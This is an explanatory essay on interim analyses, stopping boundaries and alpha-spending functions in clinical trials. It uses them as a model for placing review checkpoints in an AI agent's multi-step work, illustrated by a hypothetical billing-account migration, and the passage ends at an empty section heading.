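# Interim analyses and stopping boundaries in clinical trials as a model for checkpoints in AI agents' work

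## Interim looks at a clinical trial and checkpoints in an AI agent's work

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, and an interim analysis, or look, is an analysis of the results before the trial is complete. Because large trials can take years, their organisers examine the accumulating results on a schedule, compare them with limits they set before the first patient joined, and then continue, change or end the trial. Each extra look adds another opportunity for mistaking chance for a real effect, but too few looks can leave patients exposed to harm, or without a better treatment, for longer than necessary.

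People who use AI agents face a related problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands or changing database records. An agent run is its sequence of actions on one assigned task. A checkpoint is a planned point in the run at which someone reviews the work before it may continue. Even after a person has read and approved the agent's plan, someone still has to decide where to put the checkpoints and what counts as a reason to stop. Clinical trials involve equivalent choices, and medicine has about half a century of theory, written rules and recorded mistakes on them.

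### How a trial reaches a conclusion

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo or the standard care. The two groups, called arms, should then be alike in everything except the treatment, so a difference in outcomes that is too large to put down to chance suggests that the treatment caused it. To judge whether a difference is that large, analysts calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap between the arms at least as large as the one in the data if the treatment made no difference, an assumption called the null hypothesis. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

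A small example shows the arithmetic, and also how it can mislead. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a worthless treatment: every imaginary patient had a 30% chance of success, whichever arm they were in. After 143 patients per arm, one arm had 29 successes (20.3%) and the other had 45 (31.5%). The z-score expresses that gap in units of its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

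standard error = √(0.259 × 0.741 × (1/143 + 1/143)) ≈ 0.052

z = (0.315 − 0.203) / 0.052 ≈ 2.2

Here 0.259 is the success rate with both arms pooled, and 0.741 is the failure rate. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. A standard correction for counts that come in whole patients lowers z to about 2.0, which roughly matches the p = 0.042 that Ciolino and colleagues report. Anyone who stopped there would have announced an effect that did not exist. With one fewer patient in each arm, the result had not been significant. By the end of the trial, with roughly 350 patients per arm, the arms still differed by 16 successes, but that was only 4.5 percentage points, and the p-value was 0.212.

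The early result was unstable because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Estimates from small samples vary widely, and a person who keeps checking will sometimes look when the estimate is at its most extreme.

Statisticians call the mistake in this example, declaring an effect when there is none, a false positive or Type I error. Its permitted probability is the false positive rate, or alpha. The opposite mistake, a Type II error, is missing an effect that exists. Power is the chance of avoiding a Type II error when an effect of a stated size exists. The FDA, the American drug regulator, gives the usual values in its guidance E9 on trial statistics as 5% or less for Type I error and 10% to 20% for Type II error, which means a power of 80% to 90%.

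A trial's chance of detecting an effect depends on the size of the effect. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* includes a worked example from a real depression trial, whose planners wanted an 83% chance of detecting a 3-point advantage on a standard depression scale and accepted a 10% false positive rate to keep the trial fairly small, at 134 patients. The same trial would have had a much lower chance of detecting a 1-point advantage. A trial can therefore fail to find an effect without showing that there is none.

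The information fraction measures how far along a trial is at each look, as the share of the planned evidence collected so far. In the simulated trial it was about 41% at 143 patients per arm. In a trial that measures survival, deaths are a better measure than patients, since a thousand newly enrolled patients provide almost no evidence about how long people live. The timing of a look tends to differ a little from the plan. The depression trial had scheduled its one look for 67 patients, half the total, but the analysis took place with 59, an information fraction of 44%. The statisticians recalculated the limits for that fraction, and the trial ended there because the drug's results were slightly in the wrong direction.

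### Three reasons to stop early

The FDA defines an interim analysis as a comparison of the treatment arms, on efficacy or safety, at any time before a trial's formal completion. It distinguishes this from routine quality monitoring, in which staff check whether sites follow the protocol, whether the data are usable and whether enough patients are joining. Comparing results during the trial can raise the false positive rate, but staff can monitor quality as often as they like without affecting it, because they don't need to know which arm is doing better.

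Three findings can justify stopping a trial: the treatment clearly works, it does unacceptable harm, or the trial is unlikely to show a benefit if it continues (called stopping for futility). Ciolino and colleagues describe a real case of each.

A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot from a blocked brain artery after a stroke, stopped early for benefit. The investigators planned to enrol 690 patients, with looks after 25%, 50% and 75% of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first look, with 174 patients, the odds of a better outcome on a disability scale were 2.24 times as high with thrombectomy. The p-value was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125 for that look. The final analysis included all 221 patients who had joined by the time enrolment closed, and its odds ratio was nearly the same, at 2.28. However, the 47 extra patients are a weak test of whether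 the early result would have held up over the remaining 469.

The EARLY trial, which tested atabecestat in people with preclinical Alzheimer's disease, was stopped for harm. Investigators had randomised 557 of a planned 1,650 participants when serious rises in liver enzymes appeared. They stopped dosing immediately but followed the participants for another six months to see whether the damage persisted. They also confirmed that the drug had worsened cognition within three months, and more so at the higher dose. The trial's protocol had included no formal interim look at efficacy. Ciolino and colleagues argue that a safety review needs efficacy data too, because how much harm is tolerable depends on how much the treatment helps.

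SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, stopped for futility at the last of its four planned looks, after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 patients. Favourable outcomes occurred in 20.5% of patients under intensive control and 21.6% under standard control. The trial could stop without proof that the treatment was useless, because the remaining 249 patients were very unlikely to change the result.

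The FDA says that trials generally need more evidence to stop for benefit than to stop for harm, and that most trials of new drugs should run to their planned size. A trial that stops early for benefit leaves regulators with less information on side effects, secondary outcomes and particular groups of patients. According to *Principles and procedures for data and safety monitoring in pragmatic clinical trials*, the case for stopping is strongest when new patients would otherwise receive a treatment already shown to be worse than an available alternative. In pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary care and often rely on health records, outcome data may arrive months after the events, so enrolment can end before an interim look can show much.

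### What trials fix in advance

ICH, the council through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, released the draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* in 2025. It recommends that a trial's sponsor set the number and timing of interim looks, and the rule for acting on them, before the trial begins. It also recommends that an independent group handle the unblinded results, which identify the trial's arms. These recommendations cover when to look, what result stops the trial, and who decides.

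PACUTI is a trial of oral antibiotics for urinary tract infections with fever. Its published protocol, *Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy*, contains all three.

- **When:** one look, once half of the patients (165) have joined.
- **What:** stopping for futility if there is less than a 5% probability that the final analysis will show the new treatment to be non-inferior, meaning no worse than the comparison by more than an agreed margin. For safety there is no numerical limit. The investigators expected too few serious events for one to make sense, so the rule is that experts weigh how frequent and severe the events are and whether the drug caused them.
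- **Who:** an independent data monitoring committee (DMC) sees the results without knowing which arm is which, and recommends continuing, pausing or ending the trial. The investigators make the final decision, and must explain in writing if they depart from the recommendation.

A stopping boundary is a value that a test statistic, such as the z-score, must cross at a given look to justify stopping the trial early. A trial plan with a limited number of looks and a boundary for each is called a group sequential design. Boundaries usually change over the trial. SHINE's planners would consider stopping for futility after 500 patients only if the p-value was at least 0.949, which would mean the arms' results were almost the same. After 1,100 patients, a p-value of at least 0.293 was enough. The rule was non-binding, so the people in charge could continue the trial after a boundary was crossed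 if they had good reason.

Fixing these decisions in advance guards against mistakes by a trial's own organisers. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns that researchers who take unplanned looks after very few events run a high risk of catching the data at a random extreme, and so of greatly overestimating the benefit. Formal looks are common but far from universal. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for protocols, cites a review of 894 protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003, of which a third described interim analyses. In a set of cancer trials, 106 of 150 did. Interim looks are most useful in trials that are long and measure serious outcomes, as cancer trials tend to be and do.

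### An agent that moves 2,000 accounts

Suppose a company wants to move 2,000 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one. An AI agent proposes a plan, a manager approves it, and the agent works through the accounts in 20 batches of 100. For each batch it does the following:

1. It copies the customer records into the new system.
2. It converts each customer's price plan, discounts and unpaid balance into the new format.
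3. It compares the totals in the two systems.
4. It makes the accounts live, so that the new system emails the customers and charges them on their next billing date.
5. It deletes the batch from the old system.

The manager approved the plan, but she could not have approved each of the 2,000 conversions, because they did not exist yet. If the agent treats a yearly discount as a monthly one, some customers will pay the wrong amount, and the comparison in step 3 will not show the error if its totals leave out discounts. The agent can easily repeat the first three steps. Step 4 is harder to reverse because, even if the company refunds a wrong charge, the customer will already have received the email and perhaps paid an overdraft fee. Step 5 cannot be reversed without a backup.

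Reviews also take time. If a person needs half an hour to review a batch carefully, a checkpoint between each batch and the next means 19 reviews and nine and a half hours of work, possibly longer than the agent needs for the whole job. A single checkpoint halfway takes half an hour, but a fault in the first batch will by then have reached 1,000 accounts. Stopping also leaves the company with customers spread over two billing systems, much as the EARLY investigators still had participants to look after once dosing had ended.

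Two mistakes are possible at each checkpoint. A false stop halts a sound run, and missed harm lets a faulty run continue. If the null hypothesis is "this run is sound", a false stop is a false positive, and missed harm results from a review with too little power. After five batches the agent has processed 500 of 2,000 accounts, an information fraction of 25% on paper, but the number of accounts moved may not reflect how much evidence there is about whether the move went well. ICH warns that designs with interim decisions may suit a trial poorly when patients enrol quickly compared with the time their outcomes take to appear. An agent that moves every account in an afternoon, three weeks before the first invoices go out, is an extreme case. Checking the invoices would come too late to stop anything, so a useful checkpoint has to examine something available sooner, such as the converted records.

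Checkpoints in an agent's run have to allow for the time review takes and for steps that can't be undone. For almost any risky job, it seems sensible to write down before the run starts when the reviews will happen, what result will stop the run and who will decide. It is much less obvious that the mathematics of trial boundaries is useful for an agent. That mathematics controls errors from noisy averages, and a manager who finds one customer's record missing is not relying on an average.

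Mathematical theory and simulation give exact error rates for a stopping rule if their assumptions hold, but agent runs may break those assumptions. For example, 100 accounts that pass through the same faulty conversion are not 100 independent observations. Histories of single trials show what people did when a boundary and their own judgement disagreed, but not how often such conflicts turn out well, and the famous cases are famous partly because they were unusual. Comparisons across many trials can measure how far early stopping exaggerates a treatment's benefit, although trials that stop early may also differ from the others in other ways. Studies of committees describe who sees the results and how independent those people are, but rarely show whether a different arrangement would have led to better decisions.

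Experiments with AI agents test stopping rules on the agents themselves, but usually on tasks where the experimenters already know which runs are faulty, which the billing manager does not. Records from deployed agents cover real work and real reviewers, but companies choose what to record and publish, and the records omit harm that nobody noticed.

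## Why repeated looks raise the error rate, and the boundaries that correct for it

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false positive rate only if the analysts run it once. In the 1960s statisticians knew that repeated tests raise the rate but could not answer simple questions such as whether the increase becomes noticeable only after very many tests. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the error rate for three common kinds of data and found that a few tests are enough. With a test at the 5% level at each of five equally spaced looks, the false positive rate is 14.2%. It rises to 37.4% after 100 looks and 53.0% after 1,000.

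### Why successive tests are correlated

If the five tests were independent of one another, the rate would be higher still. Each test would have a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. They are not independent, because at each look the analysts test all the data they have, including the data they tested last time. When they look after 100 patients and again after 200, half of the patients in the second analysis were also in the first. For looks at information fractions s and t, where s is the earlier, the two z-scores have

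correlation = √(s/t)

The correlation between the z-scores at 100 and 200 patients is √0.5, or 0.71. In a trial with five equally spaced looks, the correlation between the last two z-scores is 0.89, so an unremarkable z-score at the fourth look is seldom followed by an extreme one at the fifth. Each extra look therefore adds less to the error rate than the one before. The second look adds 3.3 percentage points and the fifth adds 1.6.

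The spacing of the looks matters for the same reason. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* give an example with one look after 10 patients and another after 10,000. The two analyses share almost no data, so the error rate is 9.75%, very close to the figure for two independent tests. Two equally spaced looks give 8.3%. In *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006) calculated the worst case, in which each look has vastly more data than the one before it.

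| Looks, each tested at 5% | Error rate, equal spacing | Error rate, worst spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 31.9% | 92.3% |

Very early looks cause most of the increase in the error rate. The error rate depends only on the ratios between the information fractions, so five looks at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of the patients produce the same 14.2% as five looks spread over the whole trial. A trial with eight equal looks has reached an error rate of 12.6% by its midpoint, the same as a complete trial with four looks, and the second half adds only five points. Anyone who tested continuously from the start against a constant limit would be certain to find a significant result eventually, so unlimited looking needs a different kind of test, such as an e-process.

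### Fixing the number of looks in advance

Klim McPherson, one of the three who made the 1969 calculation, later explained it to doctors in *Statistics* (1974), a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with two short tables. According to Gluud and Thorlund's 2025 commentary for the James Lind Library, one table shows that ten unadjusted tests raise the error rate from 5% to nearly 20%. The other gives the p-value threshold that investigators should use at each test to bring the total back to 5%. For ten tests, that threshold is 1.07%.

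McPherson also told investigators to write the number and timing of the looks into the trial's protocol. The correction requires this because the right threshold depends on the number of looks. It is 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five and about 1.07% for ten. An investigator who plans for two looks but takes ten will have used too lenient a threshold from the first look.

Many cancer researchers of the period analysed results during their trials without such rules. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed trials drawn at random from an international register. Of the 40 investigators who replied, 33 had already analysed results while their trial was running, typically every four or six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. In this small sample, interim analyses were much more common than stopping rules. Gluud and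 Thorlund attribute the slow adoption of such rules partly to practical obstacles. In the 1970s investigators worked with paper forms and hand calculators, and they rarely had usable interim data in time. Statisticians then spent two decades debating which correction was best, and American and European regulators did not endorse designs of this kind in their guidance until 1998.

In a fully sequential design, analysts run a test after every pair of patients. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, considered such designs often impracticable, because cancer outcomes can take months or years to appear, data arrive late from many hospitals, and nobody has time to watch the results constantly. He also considered designs of a fixed size, with no interim looks, unethical. His compromise was the group sequential design, with a test after each of a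 few equal groups of patients.

### One trial, three boundaries

Pocock illustrated the method with real data on advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Patients had received cytoxan and prednisone, with or without a third drug, vincristine. Pocock supposed that the organisers had planned for 120 to 130 patients and five looks, one after about every 25 patients, and worked out what they would have seen. The response rate, meaning the share of patients whose tumours shrank, was higher with vincristine at all five looks, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. The table lists the z-scores (the square roots of Pocock's published chi-squared statistics) beside three sets of stopping boundaries, each of which holds the overall error rate at or very near 5%.

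| Look | Information fraction | z in the lymphoma trial | Haybittle-Peto | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The Haybittle-Peto boundary is the oldest and simplest. Haybittle proposed it in a radiology journal in 1971, and Peto and colleagues suggested a similar one in 1976. It allows a trial to stop early only if the interim z-score is 3 or more, and the final analysis uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96. Crossing 3 by chance is so rare that a few interim looks push the total error rate only slightly above 5%. To remove this excess, the organisers can require p < 0.001 at each interim look and subtract 0.001 from the final threshold for each of them. With four interim looks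 and a final analysis, the final p-value must then be below 0.046. This adjustment works however the looks are spaced and whatever test the analysts use, because the total error rate can never exceed the sum of the error rates at each look.

The drawback is the sudden drop at the end. Proschan and colleagues give the example of a trial with a z-score of 2.8 at the fourth of five looks. That is below 3, so the trial continues. In the last group of patients the treatment does worse than the control, with a z-score of −1 for that group alone. The final z-score is then

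√0.8 × 2.8 + √0.2 × (−1) ≈ 2.06

which is above 1.96. The organisers would have been unconvinced by the results at the fourth look, and then convinced after seeing additional evidence against the treatment.

Pocock's boundary uses the same z-score, 2.41, at every look, equivalent to a p-value of 0.0158. It gives a good chance of stopping early when the effect is large. But a z-score of 2.2 at the final analysis is not significant under this boundary, though it would have been if nobody had looked earlier. Most trialists also want stronger evidence early in a trial than late, and this boundary requires the same strength throughout. Pocock himself now advises against using it to stop early for benefit, although some trialists use it to monitor safety.

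O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, from 1979, starts very high and falls steadily. It is easiest to understand through a quantity called the B-value, which is the z-score multiplied by the square root of the information fraction:

B(t) = √t × z(t)

The B-value behaves like a running total that each new group of patients raises or lowers. If the treatment does nothing, each group's contribution is independent of the earlier ones. The B-value falls when the treatment does worse than the control in the latest group. The Haybittle-Peto reversal happens because the limit, expressed as a B-value, also falls between the fourth and fifth looks, and by more than the data. To rule this out, the limit must never drop from one look to the next. O'Brien and Fleming kept it constant, which makes early stopping as hard as it can be without allowing a reversal. For five looks the constant is 2.04, and dividing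 it by √t gives the z-scores in the table, such as 2.04/√0.2 = 4.56 at the first look and 2.04/√0.4 = 3.23 at the second.

The constant also means that a trial crossing the boundary has at least an even chance of ending with a significant result, even if the treatment has no effect from then on. If the B-value is exactly 2.04 at an interim look and the remaining patients add only noise, the final value is as likely to be above 2.04 as below it.

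There are also practical reasons for caution early in a trial. DeMets and Lan (1994) point out in *Interim Analysis* that early patients are not always representative of later ones, few deaths or other events have occurred, and randomisation may not yet have balanced the two arms.

None of the three boundaries would have stopped the lymphoma trial early, but they lead to different conclusions at the final analysis. The z-score of 2.06 is above the Haybittle-Peto limit and just above O'Brien and Fleming's, but well below Pocock's. Pocock described the advantage of vincristine as interesting but inconclusive, and wanted to see how long the responses lasted and how long the patients lived. An organiser who had already seen these numbers could have picked the boundary that gave the conclusion they wanted, which is a strong reason to choose the boundary before the first patient joins.

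### Looks that miss their schedule

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries both assume a fixed number of looks with equal amounts of information between them. In practice, committees schedule meetings around their members' availability. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol in 3,837 heart attack survivors, used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary with seven planned looks. Its data monitoring committee met by the calendar, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. Some statisticians criticised this after the trial. DeMets and Lan also recall the more awkward question of what the boundary would have been if the committee had asked for an extra meeting, for example a month after the sixth. The published boundaries offered no way to calculate this, but the alpha-spending function, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, did.

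A trial can fix in advance the rate at which it uses up its permitted error, rather than the boundary itself. Any boundary has such a rate. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and a permitted error of 2.5% in one direction (half of the usual two-sided 5%), a trial with four looks has used 0.21% by the midpoint and 1.05% by the three-quarter mark. A trial with eight looks has used 0.18% and 1.01% at the same points. Doubling the number of looks barely changes these amounts, so one can keep doubling until the separate points merge into a smooth curve.

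A short argument gives the formula for that curve. With unlimited looks, the question becomes how likely the B-value is to reach some level a at any time up to t when the treatment has no effect. Once the B-value has reached a, it is equally likely to be above or below a at time t, because only noise follows. So exactly half of the paths that ever reach a are above it at time t, and the chance of reaching a is twice the chance of being above it at t. The level a has to make this chance equal to α at the end of the trial, which gives a = z_(α/2), the z-score that chance alone exceeds with probability α/2. For α = 0.025 it is 2.24. The cumulative error spent by information fraction t is therefore

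α*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z_(α/2) / √t)]  (O'Brien-Fleming type)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The same approach fails for Pocock's boundary. As the number of looks grows, the constant z-score grows without limit, and in the end the trial would spend all its error at the very start. Lan and DeMets instead noticed that for a moderate number of looks the amounts follow something like a logarithmic curve, and they scaled a logarithm to run from 0 to α:

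α*(t) = α × ln[1 + (e − 1) × t]  (Pocock type)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The table shows both formulas with α = 2.5%, along with a simpler function, α × t, which spends α in proportion to the information.

| Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type | Proportional | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00005% | 0.50% | 0.74% |
| 0.4 | 0.04% | 1.00% | 1.31% |
| 0.6 | 0.38% | 1.50% | 1.77% |
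| 0.8 | 1.22% | 2.00% | 2.16% |
| 1.0 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 2.50% |

When 40% of the planned information has been collected, a trial using the Pocock-type function has spent more than half of its error allowance. A trial using the O'Brien-Fleming type has spent less than 2% by then, and it spends more than half after the 80% mark.

The statistician turns the function into boundaries one look at a time, starting with the first. The University of Washington slides show this for a trial that expects 200 deaths and uses the O'Brien-Fleming type of function.

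1. The first look comes after 58 deaths, at an information fraction of 0.29. The function allows a cumulative error of 0.00315%, and the z-score that chance exceeds with that probability is 4.00.
2. The second look comes after 110 deaths, at 0.55. The cumulative allowance is now 0.25%. The new limit must make the chance of crossing at either look equal to 0.25%, and since the first limit is already fixed, only one value works, which is 2.81.
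3. The final analysis brings the cumulative error to 2.5%, and the limit is 1.97.

Each limit depends only on the current and earlier looks and the spending function, so nobody needed to know at the first look when the second would be, or whether there would be one.

The depression trial whose single look came at 44% of the information instead of 50% used this method. According to *A gentle introduction to group sequential design*, looking early reduced the error spent at that point from 2.0% to 1.3%, out of a total of 10%. Looking late increases the error spent. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, describes a study with three looks and a Pocock-type function, whose first look was planned after 66 participants but happened after 76. The significance threshold at that look rose from 0.0226 to 0.0253, and the threshold at the second look fell from 0.0217 to 0.0204. These adjustments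 are small, and the chapter's main point is that there is a correct way to make them.

The spending function needs an information fraction, and planners sometimes estimate the total badly. Proschan and colleagues imagine a six-year trial planned for 100 deaths that has 60 after two years, when it is clear that the total will be nearer 150. If the statisticians spend error by the share of the 100 expected deaths, they will use it all before the trial ends. They can instead spend it by the share of the six years that has passed, which gives z-score limits of 5.36 after one year, 3.72 after two and 1.96 at the end. This is valid because the correlation between two z-scores depends only on the ratio of the deaths at the two looks, so the unknown total cancels out.

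### Why the schedule must not follow the results

A committee can add, drop or move looks for almost any reason except what the results show. The limit for an extra look is calculated on the assumption that the look would have happened whatever the data were. Suppose a trial has a z-score of 2.7 against a limit of 2.81, and the committee decides to meet again next month because the result is so close. With a z-score of 0.5, it would have waited a year. Extra looks then happen mostly in trials that are already near the boundary, where chance is most likely to carry the result across, so the stated error rate is no longer accurate.

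Choosing when to look based on the results appears to do little harm with the common spending functions. DeMets and Lan report that with the O'Brien-Fleming-type or Pocock-type function, the overall error rate hardly changes even if a committee more than doubles the frequency of its looks when it sees a strong trend. They also cite a worst-case analysis by Proschan and others, in which someone who deliberately abused a spending function could double the error rate. With the most common functions, however, even deliberate timing did no more harm than could reasonably happen by accident. These results depend on the spending function being smooth. If it jumps at some point, a committee that can see the results may be able to exploit the jump. The University of Washington slides still recommend specifying the number and timing of looks in advance, although the method doesn't strictly need it.

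### What looking costs and what it saves

Stricter limits make it harder to detect a real effect, so a trial with interim looks needs a larger maximum size to keep the same power. It can also stop early, which reduces its average size. *Sequential Analysis* compares the maximum and average sizes for a study designed for 90% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, with one interim look at the halfway point. The table shows total participants.

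| Design | Maximum | Average if the effect is real | Average if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim look | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 171 | 149 | 170 |
| Pocock type | 189 | 132 | 186 |

An interim look with the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary raises the maximum sample size by less than one participant. If the effect is real, a quarter of studies with this boundary stop halfway, compared with 60% with the Pocock type. The Pocock type also reduces the average sample size by nearly twice as much, but any study that continues needs 19 more participants than one without an interim look. The Haybittle-Peto limit of 3 is so close to the O'Brien-Fleming-type limit of 2.96 at the halfway point that the maximum and average sample sizes in this design would be nearly the same. When there is no effect, none of the designs saves many participants, because these limits allow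 stopping only for a difference between the groups. To save participants in that case, the trial needs a futility rule.

The Pocock boundary also requires a larger trial as the number of looks increases. Proschan and colleagues report that a trial with 90% power must be 10% larger with two looks, 21% larger with five and 27% larger with ten than a trial with a single final analysis. For the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the increases are 1%, 3% and 4%. Adding a Pocock boundary with two looks without adding patients lowers the power from about 85% to 81%.

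The gains from extra looks shrink quickly. In the table, a single interim look with the O'Brien-Fleming type reduces the average size to 88% of a study with no looks. A trial in the University of Washington slides has three interim looks, with the same type of function and the same power. It needs at most 168 patients per arm, compared with 165 without looks, and the stopping probabilities in the slides imply an average of about 128, or 78% of 165. The first interim look saves 12 percentage points, and two more together save only another 10. Each look also takes work that these numbers leave out, since staff have to collect and clean the data and a committee has to meet. From experience, DeMets and Lan advise taking two looks in the first half of a trial and two or three more at equal intervals after that.

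A first look can come too early to be of much use for showing benefit. In a trial with five equally spaced looks, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and 90% power, the first look comes with 20% of the information. If the treatment works as well as planned, the expected z-score at that look is about 1.5, and the limit is 4.56. The chance of crossing it is about one in a thousand, and a trial that did cross would show an effect at least three times as large as planned. With Pocock's boundary the chance is about 21%, but a trial that stops there must show an effect at least one and a half times the planned size, which should make its organisers suspicious of the estimate. Early looks are still useful because they can catch unexpected harm or other problems with the trial. DeMets and Lan recommend them mainly for finding major problems, along with any benefit that is much larger than expected.

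By the same arithmetic, the company moving 2,000 accounts in 20 batches is at an information fraction of 5% when it reviews the first batch. The O'Brien-Fleming-type limit at that point is a z-score of about 10. A manager who used that boundary for her checkpoints would almost never stop a run at the first one on statistical grounds, although stopping then would protect the most customers. The boundary suits a trial because a premature claim that a drug works can mislead doctors for years, and the remaining patients can usually wait for a better answer.

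### What the calculations assume

All of these error rates except the adjusted Haybittle-Peto one depend on the z-scores following a normal distribution with a known correlation between looks. This is a good approximation in large trials for many kinds of outcome, including averages, proportions and survival times, but a poor one in small samples. The University of Washington slides give the example of a design with four looks, a Pocock limit of 2.36 and a first look after only five patients per arm. When there is no effect, an ordinary t-statistic has about a 2.3% chance of crossing that limit in one direction at the first look, where the design allows 0.91%. Using p-values from the correct t-distribution largely fixes the problem. There is little point in making the thresholds very precise, though. *Sequential Analysis* notes that nobody will notice the difference between 0.0194 and 0.02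 in a lifetime of testing, and that most research is too messy to justify the extra digits.

The calculations also apply to only one outcome, chosen in advance. Pocock noted that a cancer trial may measure tumour shrinkage, survival, side effects and time without disease, and that some of these are likely to show a significant difference when others don't. He proposed giving one measure priority and using the rest as an informal check. A committee that would stop for any of four outcomes has four sets of chances to be wrong, and a boundary for one outcome doesn't correct for the other three.

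It matters much less if a committee continues a trial after a boundary for benefit has been crossed. Continuing can only lower the chance of a false positive, because some trials that would have declared an effect at that look will not declare one later. But it wastes the error allowance that the trial spent at that look. DeMets and Lan recover the allowance by treating the crossed limit as if it had been infinitely high, so that the trial spent nothing there, and moving the allowance to later looks. They regard boundaries as guidelines. A committee may reasonably continue after a crossing if, for example, a drug delays the onset of AIDS but deaths are going the wrong way. It may also stop a trial without a crossing because of side effects or news from another study, although the organisers can't then claim a significant result.

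Independence is the assumption most likely to fail outside medicine. The formula √(s/t) holds because each new group of patients brings evidence that does not depend on earlier groups' results. Statisticians can handle some exceptions, such as trials that measure the same patients repeatedly, but they need a more complicated calculation and must know how the measurements are related. The billing agent's accounts are a harder case. If the company has 12 price plans and the agent applies one rule to each, 2,000 conversions may contain little more information than 12, and any boundary based on the number of accounts would be wrong from the first checkpoint.

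## Rules for stopping because of harm or because success has become unlikely

The original boundaries of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming are symmetric, so stopping a trial because a new drug is worse requires evidence as strong as stopping because it is better. Few organisers want that, so many trials set separate limits for harm and benefit.

### Why harm needs less evidence

A false claim that a new drug is harmful usually does less damage than a false claim that it works. Patients miss a treatment that might have helped them, but their care stays as it was. Waiting for more evidence also exposes the patients in the trial to any harm for longer. A clear lack of benefit is reason enough to abandon a new drug, even without proof of harm.

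That last argument fails for treatments already in use. If a trial of a widely prescribed drug stops on a weak trend towards harm, many doctors will keep prescribing it. CAST tested drugs that doctors already gave for irregular heartbeats, so firm evidence of harm was valuable in itself. Early harm can also mislead when the benefit comes later. An operation may cause deaths in its first month but prevent more over the next five years.

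Suppose a trial plans for 200 deaths and five equally spaced looks, with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for benefit and Pocock's for harm. With arms of equal size, the z-score is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. The table shows the smallest imbalance that crosses each boundary, with deaths on the drug first and deaths in the control arm second.

| Deaths so far | Stop for harm | Stop for benefit |
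|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 v 12 | 5 v 35 |
| 80 | 51 v 29 | 25 v 55 |
| 120 | 74 v 46 | 45 v 75 |
| 160 | 96 v 64 | 65 v 95 |
| 200 | 118 v 82 | 85 v 115 |

At the first look, 16 extra deaths on the drug are enough to stop the trial for harm, but it takes 30 fewer deaths to stop for benefit. The benefit limit stays at 30 deaths throughout because the O'Brien–Fleming boundary holds the B-value constant. By the fourth look, stopping for harm takes a larger difference in deaths than stopping for benefit, which is hard to defend. One remedy is to set the harm limit at −1.96 at every look. This would cause a false alarm in about 7% of trials of a harmless drug, compared with 2.5% under Pocock's limit. The 7% is half of the 14.2% for five unadjusted two-sided looks. Neither harm limit can produce a false claim of benefit, so the choice depends on how many useful drugs the organisers are willing to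 lose to false alarms.

### Repeated checks of serious adverse events

Death is a single outcome that the organisers choose in advance, but adverse events come in many kinds, and committees usually review them more often than efficacy. If a trial of a harmless drug tracks 20 unrelated kinds of adverse event and tests each one five times without adjustment, the chance that at least one kind will look significantly worse on the drug at some point is about 77%. A rule that stopped the trial at any such difference would stop most such trials.

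Strict correction for all 20 would make the trial more likely to miss real harm, because serious reactions are often rare and a trial has little power to detect them. A trial needs about 30,000 patients on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000, and one case would not show that the drug caused it.

A formal rule works best when the investigators know which harm to look for. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) gives the example of REST, a group sequential trial of a rotavirus vaccine in up to 100,000 infants. It was designed to measure the risk of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had left the American market after doctors linked it to that condition, so the investigators could specify the event in advance and make the trial large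 enough to detect it. They needed only a subset of the infants to measure efficacy.

Rules in early cancer trials can also be based on harm, because these trials aim to find the highest tolerable dose. In the continual reassessment method, investigators choose each new dose based on the toxic reactions seen so far. The method can fail if reactions appear late. The FDA warns that groups of patients may receive quickly rising doses before anyone knows the effects of earlier doses, and advises planners to consider the speed of escalation when they choose the rule.

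### Harm that nobody foresaw

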